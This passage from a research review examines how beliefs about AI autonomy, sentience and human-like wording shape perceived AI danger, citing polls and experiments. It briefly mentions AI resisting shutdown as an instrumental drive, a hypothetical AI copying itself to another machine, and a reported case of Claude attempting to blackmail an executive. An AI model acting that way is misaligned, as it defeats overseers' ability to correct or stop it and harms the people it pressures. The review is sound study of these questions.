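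In the same poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Because the question combined these two claims, voters who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

Vaguer wording allows even more interpretations. Futurism reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of over 4,400 people in which 67% believed that AI will have consequences beyond our control. A respondent who expects mass unemployment could agree with this and still think that AI has no desires and that anyone could shut it off.

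### How people explain the danger

Polls like these show that people are worried, but not how they think the harm would happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this reasoning in long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists, technology executives and others often discuss AI. The guests are prominent people chosen by the host, so the results can't show how common any view is among the public.

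The study covered nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's views on AI risk, then broke them down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

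The models then grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story they relied on. The table shows some of the stories related to AI's goals and to shutdown.

| Causal story | Side | Arguments | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces or kills humans | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger is human misuse | Optimistic | 8 | 8 |
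| AI did not evolve, so it lacks drives such as self-preservation | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Humans fail to understand or predict alien AI minds | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |
| Hostile machines rise up against their creators | Pessimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Humans can oversee AI and unplug it | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI will have an instinct for self-preservation only if its design produces one | Pessimistic | 1 | 1 |

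Guests feared a hostile uprising, which Koçak and colleagues compare to *The Terminator* and *Frankenstein*, less often than a system that harms people while pursuing some other goal. Two optimistic speakers argued that a century of robot fiction had taught the public to expect a takeover.

Self-preservation plays a different part in several of these stories. For guests who feared a superintelligence with the wrong goals, it was often a means to an end, since a system that no longer runs cannot achieve anything. Optimists who said that AI lacks evolved drives had in mind an instinct like an animal's. The one speaker who made it a matter of design agreed that such an instinct is not inevitable, but counted it as a danger because designers could still produce it. Guests could therefore contradict one another about whether AI will "want to survive" while meaning different things by it. (Whether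 a survival drive would need feelings is a further question.)

Someone who sees no desires in a chatbot could still accept some of the pessimistic arguments, because they do not require AI to want anything. In the story about alien minds, a superintelligence need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and the danger is that people fail to recognise what it is doing. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that nobody has ever built such software.

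The counts are less certain than they look in the table. Two doctoral students checked whether the models had represented the guests' reasoning correctly in 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. That check didn't cover the separate step of sorting the arguments into stories, and different models might have grouped them differently. Some groups have only four or five arguments, so moving one or two would change the order of the groups.

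The guests' disputes were also mostly about the future. Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the basic points on which they conflicted. About two-thirds of these points were about causes or forecasts, and only 19% were about present or past facts. AIMS respondents, however, were rating the language models of 2023. A respondent could rate those models zero for "deciding their own goals" and still expect a later system to resist being switched off.

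## Does believing that an AI has a mind make it seem more dangerous?

It does, slightly, if people believe the AI is autonomous. In experiments, people who read that an AI sets its own goals and acts independently rated AI as a little more harmful than did people who read the opposite. Reading that an AI has feelings raised perceived harm in one experiment but had no clear effect in two larger ones. Both descriptions changed how much mind people saw in the AI far more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

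### Early evidence from robots

Psychologists asked this question about robots before most people had used a chatbot. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group rated robots in general as more threatening and was more opposed to robotics research.

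Złotowski and his co-authors measured realistic threats, which are to jobs, resources and safety, and identity threats, which are to people's sense that humans are distinctive. Both statistically accounted for part of the opposition to research, but realistic threats were often the stronger factor.

However, the description combined autonomy with disobedience. A viewer could worry about a robot that doesn't follow commands without seeing any mind in it, just as a driver worries about a car whose brakes fail.

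A robot's appearance can also seem threatening. Nijssen, Damen and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of mechanical, humanoid and very human-like robots. Human-like robots seemed threatening partly because they blurred the distinction between people and machines. Someone could feel this threat without first deciding that the robot thinks or feels. A chatbot has no body, so if it blurs the same distinction, it must do so mainly through language.

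*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that the psychologists Michael Kitchens and Brian Meier found in 2025 that an AI with both cognitive and emotional abilities scares people more than an AI with only one of the two. The cognitive abilities in this finding are not the same as autonomy.

### The Corion experiments

Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate autonomy from sentience by describing an AI with either, both or neither. They first ran three pilot studies with 374 Americans to check that their descriptions matched what ordinary people mean by the two words. In the first pilot, participants defined autonomy as independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and associated sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, other participants ranked the capacities that belong to each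 concept, and in the third, a new group tested draft descriptions.

The main experiments had 2,702 participants in total, all US adults recruited through Prolific. They read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

Experiment 1 varied only Corion's autonomy. One group read that Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world". In their example, Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, then abandoned its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The other group read that Corion "cannot turn themselves on ever". In their example, Corion stayed off after the breeze until someone turned it on for a new calculation.

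Experiment 2 varied Corion's sentience and did not mention its autonomy. The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and moods that ranged from mild irritation to intense excitement, and it took intense pleasure in the breeze. The other Corion felt nothing and could not perceive the world around it.

Experiment 3 combined the two sets of descriptions to make four versions of Corion: autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 repeated this with about twice as many people and removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case these words brought their own associations.

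After the description, everyone read the same short story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants then rated Corion's mental capacities on sliders from 0 to 100 and answered questions about robots and AI in general on scales from 1 to 7. Perceived harm was the average of three of these answers, including agreement that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

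### Effects on perceived harm

The table gives the size of the main effects as Cohen's d. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | People | Capacity varied | Mind seen in Corion | Moral treatment of AI | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | 1.47 | 0.44 | 0.28 | – |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | 2.14 | – | 0.32 | 0.30 |
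| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.24 | – |
| 3 | 741 | Sentience | 2.48 | 0.41 | – | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.11 | – |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentience | 1.96 | 0.28 | – | – |

For Experiments 3 and 4, the values of d are conversions from the F statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report. An F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. When two groups are about the same size, d is roughly twice the square root of F divided by the number of people. For autonomy and perceived harm in Experiment 4, F was 4.10, so

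d ≈ 2 × √(4.10 / 1,451) ≈ 0.11.

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. The effects were small even by the standards of psychology. Take one random reader of the autonomous version in Experiment 1 and one random reader of the other version. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two such people has a standard deviation √2 times that of individual answers. The chance that the first reader reports more harm is then

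Φ(0.28 / √2) = Φ(0.198) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The reader of the autonomous version would therefore report more harm about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if autonomy made no difference. The same calculation gives about 53% for Experiment 4. For the amount of mind that people saw in Corion in Experiment 1, it gives 85%.

The effect of autonomy on perceived harm also shrank as the samples grew. Small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect, and Pauketat and colleagues had planned Experiment 1 to detect a medium effect, not one as small as 0.28. The largest experiment is probably the best single guide, but its evidence is not very strong. Its p-value was .043, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if autonomy had no effect. Weighting the three experiments by sample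 size gives an average d of about 0.16, or a 55% chance that a reader of the autonomous version reports more harm than a reader of the other version.

Even this small effect required an extreme difference in belief. In Experiment 1, the average rating of Corion's autonomy was 11.6 out of 100 in one group and 74.7 in the other, while perceived harm differed by about half a point on the seven-point scale. People's actual beliefs about chatbots vary less, with a standard deviation of about 31 points for the AIMS item on seeking power. If perceived harm rises in proportion to perceived autonomy, a 31-point difference in belief would correspond to a difference in perceived harm of only about d = 0.14.

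### Does sentience frighten people because they assume it brings autonomy?

In Experiment 2, sentience raised perceived harm slightly more than autonomy had in Experiment 1, but it had no detectable effect in Experiments 3 and 4, which were three and six times as large. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience frightens people when they assume that a sentient AI is also autonomous. Readers in Experiment 2 could assume this because they were not told whether Corion was autonomous, while all readers in the later experiments were.

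The pilot studies offer some support for this. Participants ranked free will among the important capacities that make up sentience, and it was also central to their idea of autonomy. Someone who thinks that beings with feelings have free will would expect a sentient AI to make its own choices.

The ratings of Corion also fit this explanation. In Experiment 2, the sentient description raised perceived autonomy by 37 points, although it didn't mention autonomy. This was 59% of the 63-point rise that the autonomous description produced in Experiment 1. When readers had separate information about autonomy, the sentient description affected this rating much less. Judging by the F statistics, its effect was only about 13% as large as the autonomous description's in Experiment 3 and about 17% as large in Experiment 4. Readers mostly stopped assuming that sentience brings autonomy, and the effect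 of sentience on perceived harm mostly disappeared too.

By a rough calculation, assumed autonomy could explain about half of the increase in perceived harm in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, 63 points of perceived autonomy added 0.48 points of perceived harm. At that rate, the 37 points in Experiment 2 should add about 0.28, but the observed increase was 0.53. Something else about the sentient Corion might account for the rest. However, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.12 to 0.93, so assumed autonomy could also explain all of it, with the excess due to chance.

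The effect may have disappeared for other reasons. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, and Pauketat and colleagues note that news about AI had changed. People used to a friendly chatbot may have found an AI with feelings less alarming. The researchers also considered whether the labels in Experiment 3 had confused participants by separating two ideas that usually go together. Experiment 4 counts against this, because even without the labels, sentience still had no detectable effect on perceived harm.

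The claim that Corion has "unlimited sensing capacities" could also have frightened readers of Experiment 2, since it sounds like it describes a surveillance system. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the sentient Corion of the later experiments had the same capacities. Still, the sentient version differed from the other in more than its feelings.

Repeating Experiment 2 today would help settle this. If a sentient Corion still raised perceived harm when the description left autonomy open, the change in the news could not explain the later results, and the assumption of autonomy would be the best remaining explanation. If it had no effect, the passage of time would seem the more likely explanation. Experiment 4 could not test this because it removed the labels but still told readers whether Corion could act independently.

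Pauketat and colleagues also used the data from Experiment 4 for exploratory path analyses, which estimate whether an effect passes through an intermediate belief. They found preliminary evidence that the descriptions influenced perceived harm by raising perceived autonomy. But participants who were already afraid of AI might have rated Corion as more autonomous because of that fear.

### How sure is it that autonomy frightens people more?

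Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. The evidence favors this conclusion, but less strongly than the number of significant results suggests. Autonomy and sentience had almost equal effects in Experiments 1 and 2. In Experiment 4, the effect of autonomy was about 0.11 and that of sentience about 0.06 in absolute size. Autonomy's effect was just significant and sentience's was not, but the two are too close for this difference in significance to be strong evidence that autonomy matters more.

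Most of the evidence that autonomy has a larger effect than sentience comes from Experiment 3, where the effect of autonomy was 0.24 and that of sentience was about 0.02. Weighted by sample size, the average effect of sentience across the three experiments that tested it is no more than about 0.08, half that of autonomy. This difference could be due to chance.

In the paper's meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (d = 0.90 compared with 0.70). But that average covers seven different outcomes, and the very large effects on judgments of Corion's mind dominate it, so it does not show that sentience is more frightening.

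The experiments also give little reason to think that combining autonomy and sentience makes an AI seem especially harmful. Pauketat and colleagues had predicted that the autonomous and sentient Corion would produce the most perceived harm. In Experiment 3, it scored higher than the version with neither capacity and the version that was only sentient (p = .049 for both), but not reliably higher than the version that was only autonomous. In Experiment 4, no two versions differed significantly.

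This is hard to reconcile with the result from Kitchens and Meier. Every Corion could calculate and solve problems, and a sentient Corion also had emotional abilities, so their result implies that it should have frightened people more than an unfeeling one. This happened only in Experiment 2. The results may differ because the questions did. Kitchens and Meier studied fear and existential threat, whereas someone who finds Corion creepy may not expect AI to harm future generations.

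If autonomy is the more frightening capacity, one plausible reason is that people regard it as uniquely human. Pauketat and colleagues point to research on what people think is special about being human. Uniquely human capacities seem more threatening in a non-human than capacities that people share with animals, such as pain, because the shared ones don't challenge people's idea of humanity.

The other reason is practical. An AI that sets its own goals might do something nobody asked for, and one that can turn itself on is harder to keep switched off. Złotowski and his co-authors found evidence for both reasons, with somewhat more for the practical one. The Corion experiments cannot separate the two reasons because their harm scale did not distinguish threats to safety from threats to human identity.

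### Moral concern and support for bans

The autonomous Corion made people both more worried about AI and more considerate towards it, so the two attitudes are not opposites. In all three experiments that varied autonomy, readers of the autonomous version agreed more strongly with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect".

Sentience increased moral concern, with less sign of fear. Its effect on moral treatment narrowly missed significance in Experiment 2 (p = .054) but was clear in Experiments 3 and 4. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether considerations of fairness apply to AI, and sentience raised agreement in all three experiments. In Experiment 4, the version with neither capacity received the least moral concern, but the version with both received little more than those with only one. Either capacity may have given participants enough reason to care about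 how people treat an AI.

The story about the unfair boss may have strengthened these effects. It presents Corion as a victim, which gives readers who think it has feelings an obvious reason for sympathy. A story in which Corion refused an order might have produced less concern and more fear.

The results for bans are less consistent. Participants said whether they supported banning several advanced developments, including sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans. Autonomy had no significant effect on this support in any experiment. Sentience increased it in Experiment 2, decreased it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. A real effect would be unlikely to reverse unless something important had changed between the experiments, so it is safest to conclude that there is no evidence of a stable effect. Pauketat and colleagues found that leaving out the item on sentient AI, which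 could have distorted the results, made little difference.

Autonomy increased perceived harm but not support for bans, even though people who saw more harm were considerably more in favour of bans (correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58). National surveys find a similar link between perceived risk and support for regulation. But a small increase in perceived harm should produce an even smaller increase in support. If perceived harm led to support at the rate these correlations imply, autonomy would have raised support for bans by a d of about 0.14 in Experiment 1, 0.11 in Experiment 3 and 0.06 in Experiment 4. These samples were too small to detect effects of that size reliably.

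The proposed bans also had little to do with Corion. A reader alarmed by an assistant that chooses its own goals has no particular reason to ban AI-enhanced humans, and might instead want a law requiring such assistants to have an off switch. The experiments therefore do not show whether belief in AI autonomy increases support for more relevant laws.

### How far the results apply to real chatbots

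Participants read a description that presented Corion's autonomy or sentience as fact, so they did not decide for themselves whether it had these capacities. The experiments therefore show what people infer about danger once they accept that an AI has such capacities, but not whether using a chatbot leads anyone to accept it. Someone who chats with Claude has only its replies to judge from, and may be unsure, change their mind or never consider the question.

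The versions of Corion also differed from each other more than most people think real chatbots do. The sentient Corion in Experiment 2 scored 69 out of 100 for sentience, while no real AI system in the study by Ladak and colleagues averaged above 17 for experience. A modest change in how people see ChatGPT may therefore not have even the small effects found here.

On the other hand, the experiments may underestimate how dangerous an autonomous AI seems. Participants read about one assistant, Corion, but then judged the harm from robots and AI in general, so they could have found Corion alarming and still considered it an exception. Corion also did only harmless things with its freedom, such as reading about the weather. If it had copied itself to another computer, participants might have perceived much more harm, but it would have been difficult to tell whether they feared its autonomy or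 what it did.

The autonomous description presented Corion as having its own goals and motivations, acting independently, and being able to turn itself on. Any of these could have caused the increase. To separate fear of an AI's goals from fear that nobody can switch it off, researchers would need to compare a version that has its own goals but a reliable off switch with one that only follows instructions but cannot be turned off.

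Pauketat and colleagues report that they excluded 114 people from the "neither" group in Experiment 4 for failing an attention check, compared with 9, 22 and 21 in the other groups. The figure of 114 would be a serious problem if it were correct, because losing nearly a quarter of one group could undo the benefit of random assignment. The people who remained might be more patient or more interested in AI than those in the other groups.

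But 114 is almost certainly a misprint for 14. The researchers recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and analysed the answers of 1,451. That leaves 66 people who failed the check, which matches the total for the groups if 114 is changed to 14 (14 + 9 + 22 + 21). The corrected figures still differ a little between groups, but not enough to cast much doubt on the results.

### Studies closer to everyday AI

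It is hard to find experiments that vary how much of a mind a real, named chatbot appears to have and then measure how dangerous people think it is. The closest independent test is *Suspicious of AI?* by Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025). Like Pauketat and colleagues, they invented AI systems, but they made them resemble products that people already use. These included ShopWise, which recommends purchases in a shopping app, and ChatBanker, a chatbot that helps customers use a banking app and gives financial advice.

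In these studies, autonomy meant needing less input from users. The highly autonomous ShopWise did not need instructions, and the highly autonomous ChatBanker could give personalised answers without users first entering information. Neither was described as having desires or choosing its own goals.

Zhao and colleagues also varied whose interests the AI served. Some participants read that it worked to benefit users, and others read that it worked to benefit the app's developers or the bank. The table shows how much each change raised the perceived threat to society, as values of d calculated from the published averages.

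| AI system | Participants | More autonomous | Serves the company instead of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise | 400 in the US | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| ChatBanker | 400 in the US | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ShopWise, repeated | 797 in the US and China | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The effects of autonomy for ShopWise are similar to those in the first and third Corion experiments, which is encouraging because the studies differ. The effect for ChatBanker, the only chatbot, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

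The descriptions of ChatBanker hardly changed how autonomous people thought it was, so this result does not show that people are more relaxed about autonomous chatbots. Perceived autonomy differed by only 0.5 points on a seven-point scale between its two versions, compared with 1.4 points between the first pair of ShopWise descriptions. For both systems, each additional point of perceived autonomy came with about 0.4 more points of perceived threat. Comparing the systems this way assumes that the descriptions affected threat only by changing perceived autonomy. Still, a stronger description of an autonomous banking chatbot might well have produced a clearer result.

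The ShopWise result has a different weakness. Participants may have feared surveillance by the company more than the AI's independence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their autonomous version raised the possibility of privacy invasions, and an app that makes recommendations without instructions presumably has to learn what people want by watching them.

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in conspiracy beliefs, which autonomy clearly affected in every experiment. Participants who read about the more autonomous systems agreed more with statements that governments or corporations use the AI to control society, or that the AI itself plots against people. In an initial survey of 300 Americans, responses to the two kinds of statement were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one scale. Many people who suspect AI seem not to distinguish sharply between an AI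 that has sinister goals and one that sinister people control.

In two of the three experiments, whose interests the AI served affected perceived threat more than its autonomy did. An AI can seem dangerous to people who don't believe it has a mind. For example, a chatbot that serves a bank at its customers' expense can seem threatening even to someone who is certain it has no goals of its own.

Zhao and colleagues' initial survey also helps with a problem that affects all these experiments. An autonomous AI may sound more intelligent, so its intelligence might be what frightens people. In the survey, perceived autonomy had a modest correlation with perceived threat to society (0.28), while perceived intelligence had almost none (0.05). Intelligence may even be reassuring in some respects. In the experiment reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read that an AI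 was more intelligent expected it to behave more morally.

People who describe their own encounters with AI rarely report simple fear. Gamez, Rodriguez and their co-authors collected accounts from 266 people of a time when an AI had seemed to show signs of a mind. Most mentioned their emotions, including unease and confusion but also surprise, amazement, happiness and amusement. The accounts cannot show what caused these feelings, and they predate ChatGPT, but they suggest that seeing a mind in an AI can be pleasant or merely strange.

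### When too little mind is the problem

In some jobs, people may fear an AI because they think it has too little mind. Dong, Conway and colleagues propose in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* that fear depends on the match between the psychological traits a job requires and those people think an AI could have. They asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. As they had predicted before collecting the data, this match helped to explain how fear varied.

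For example, someone who believes that a good care worker needs compassion, and that no AI can feel any, has a reason to fear an AI carer. They might fear it less if they came to believe that it had feelings. The same change of belief would make little difference to their opinion of an AI that only does calculations.

This may partly explain why sentience had so little effect on fear in the later Corion experiments. Corion calculated, solved problems and looked things up, and an assistant doesn't need feelings to do those tasks. If Corion had been a therapist or a nurse, sentience could have made it less frightening to some participants and more frightening to others. An experiment that varied Corion's job as well as its capacities could test this.

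## Does human-like language about AI change how people judge it?

Human-like language about AI probably changes people's judgments only a little, at least after one reading. People who watch a video presenting chatbots as caring companions attribute more of a mind to them. But when researchers kept the substance of a text the same and replaced words such as "think" with mechanical ones, readers' views of AI's risks hardly changed. Human-like descriptions also did little to increase trust in AI products. The evidence is least settled on loss of control. Wording about language models may have a small effect on how people judge that risk, but the best experiment was too small to detect it.

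### The case against "think" and "hallucinate"

Engineers and journalists describe AI in words first used for people. They say that a language model "understands" a question, "thinks" about it and "hallucinates" if its answer is false. Freire and colleagues discuss Mills and Angell's objection to "hallucinates". A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, so the word suggests that the model perceived reality and then stopped perceiving it correctly. But a model can produce a false sentence without perceiving anything. Mills and Angell prefer the term "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user.

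People have objected to human-like language about AI since at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Bender and Inie (2026) quote him in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They also object to sentences that present AI as the one acting ("the model creates realistic video") and to verbs of conversation such as "asked" and "told". They recommend saying what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" implies that the model has skills. They returned to the subject a month later with Peter Zukerman in the journal *First Monday*.

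Some human-like words used about AI have a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this "strategic polysemy" and give "hallucination" and "agent" as examples, in a paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). A speaker can intend the technical meaning while the audience understands the everyday one.

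Critics expect this language to cause harm. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, warns of "overblown fears and hopes". People who think AI chooses its own goals may feel that nobody controls it, or blame it for harm its developers caused. They may also trust it because it seems to mean well. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something makes the company's responsibility less clear, and that such language encourages the belief that AI is beyond human control.

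This case combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about readers. "The model thinks" could be inaccurate even if it misled nobody, and surveying readers couldn't settle whether it is accurate. Placani argues that anthropomorphism distorts the reasoning behind a moral judgment but not necessarily the verdict, so a person could reach a sensible level of worry about AI through a bad argument. But if human-like words inflate fear or trust, people who read them should answer questions about AI differently from people who read plain ones. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, call this effect a "largely unexamined assumption".

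### Machines, tools and companions

Human-like language could make AI frightening by leading people to see more of a mind in it. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such language changes how much of a mind people see. Their participants were 470 US adults who had at most a basic knowledge of AI. About a quarter watched no video. The others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator and style of animation. The machine video explained that language models predict the next word. The tool video suggested uses, such as summarising text, and the companion video compared using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you".

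Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Chen and colleagues sorted these into the body, heart and mind groups that Weisman and colleagues proposed. The table gives the average ratings.

| Video | All 40 capacities | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
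| Tool | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

Only the companion video made a reliable difference. It raised the overall average by 0.48 points compared with no video. The standard error of 0.07 for a group of 117 implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 between people, so

d ≈ 0.48 / 0.76 ≈ 0.63,

which is a medium-sized effect. The increase was similar in all three groups of capacities, and Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign that the video raised one group more than another. It therefore did not specifically make people think that language models have feelings.

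The body group is relevant to judgments of danger because it includes having desires, intentions and free will, as well as hunger and tiredness. The companion video mentioned none of these, but Chen and colleagues point out that ratings of "having intentions" still rose. Ratings of the five capacities that they identified in the video, such as understanding how others feel, rose by 0.99 points, while ratings of the other 35 rose by 0.39. The idea of a companion apparently led people to infer capacities that the video did not mention.

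The experiment does not show that a few human-like words would have the same effect. The companion video made claims that the others did not, and people may simply believe a confident narrator who says a chatbot is like a caring friend. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The sample was unusual too, since about two-thirds were women and, according to the published figures, 94% had at least a bachelor's degree.

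The machine video lowered the overall average rating by only 0.09 points, which could be chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that mechanical explanations will correct the public's beliefs. Body ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and could not fall far, but mind ratings, which cover capacities such as knowing things and making choices, had plenty of room to fall and barely moved.

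In the Corion experiments, even very large changes in how much mind people saw in an AI produced only small changes in perceived harm. Chen and colleagues did not ask about danger.

### The same articles in two wordings

Hou and colleagues tested a subtler change than a new video script by editing published articles to make the language more or less human-like while keeping the substance the same. Some articles were about large language models, and others were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

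To make a text plainer, Hou and colleagues replaced verbs that people associate with human activity and rewrote sentences so that AI was a tool rather than the actor. For example, "AI is crafting content" could become "AI is being used to produce content". They did the reverse to make a text more human-like. In the human-like version of an article on language models, originally from *MIT Technology Review*, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The plain version has "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

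Hou and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the United States through Prolific between January and May 2026. They sought participants with no background in computer science and analysed the answers of 815. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages drawn from three articles. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Participants also took a short test after each article, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine test answers right.

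A fifth group read warnings of catastrophe, to check whether a single session could change people's minds. If it couldn't, a finding of no difference would mean little. The packet contained a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

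### What a Bayes factor measures

An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to showing that wording makes no difference. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment had too few people to find one. Hou and colleagues therefore relied on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(results if wording has no effect) / P(results if wording has some effect).

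A Bayes factor of 5 for no effect means that the results were five times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now favour "no effect" by five to one, while someone who initially favoured an effect by ten to one should still favour it, but only by two to one. A Bayes factor of 0.2 for no effect is the same as a Bayes factor of 5 for an effect, because each ratio is the inverse of the other.

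Hou and colleagues follow the convention that a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

### What changing the words did

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes. When they combined the texts on language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The table gives Bayes factors for no effect on six of the outcomes.

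| Outcome | Language models | Recommendation systems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI's overall impact on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Responsibility of the AI itself | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI will equal or surpass human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |

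The figures for responsibility count against the worry that human-like language leads people to hold companies less responsible. However, Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor in which framing AI as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the AI and its creators. The two results may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues varied the wording of general articles and then gave everyone the same scenarios to judge. They did not test whether people blame a company less when they read in a news report of an accident that the company's AI "decided" something.

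The Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expected if wording did matter. For five-point scales, Hou and colleagues assumed that the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5 points. This gives a lot of weight to large effects, since even the warnings of catastrophe changed people's view of AI's impact on society by only 0.40 points. A Bayes factor can therefore favour "no effect" simply because the result is closer to zero than to the large effects that the assumption allows.

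The arithmetic is simplest when an experiment finds a difference of exactly zero. In that case,

Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + τ²/s²),

where s is the standard error of the difference. For the language model texts and AI's impact on society, the difference was almost zero, and the published figures imply that s was about 0.076. With τ = 0.5 the formula gives 6.65, very near the 6.64 in the table. With τ = 0.25 it gives only 3.4, although the data are the same.

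Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis with τ halved and describe the results as generally consistent. They are consistent in that no outcome passed the threshold for an effect, but the evidence for no effect became much weaker. The number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect from a single text's wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

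### The uncertain result on loss of control

For language models, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive (Bayes factor 1.94). This outcome deserves a closer look because it is the one closest to the fear that AI has a will of its own.

Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points among people who read the human-like text and by 0.41 points among those who read the plain one. These falls mean little on their own because participants judged mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and more alarming ones afterwards, including that humans may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. The statements changed in the same way for both groups, so the two falls can be compared. Relative to where each group started, agreement was 0.12 points higher after the human-like text.

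The estimated effect is in the direction critics predict. The p-value of .122 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.28, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. Relative to the spread of individual changes, the estimate is a d of about 0.17, close to the average effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the Corion experiments, although those used a different measure. Researchers would need about 1,100 readers for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this size, but only 337 people read about language models.

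An effect specific to chatbots remains possible despite the much stronger combined Bayes factor of 7.14. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction, so averaging the two technologies brings the estimate close to zero and would hide an effect that exists only for language models. Hou and colleagues' test of whether the two technologies differ was inconclusive on this outcome.

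The subject of the text affected people's answers more than its wording did. Across both wordings, agreement with the loss-of-control statements fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and by about 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. The difference between these two drops is roughly three times as large as the difference between the two wordings of the language model text. Reading about shopping suggestions presumably makes people less inclined to imagine an AI that nobody can turn off.

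### What the warnings changed

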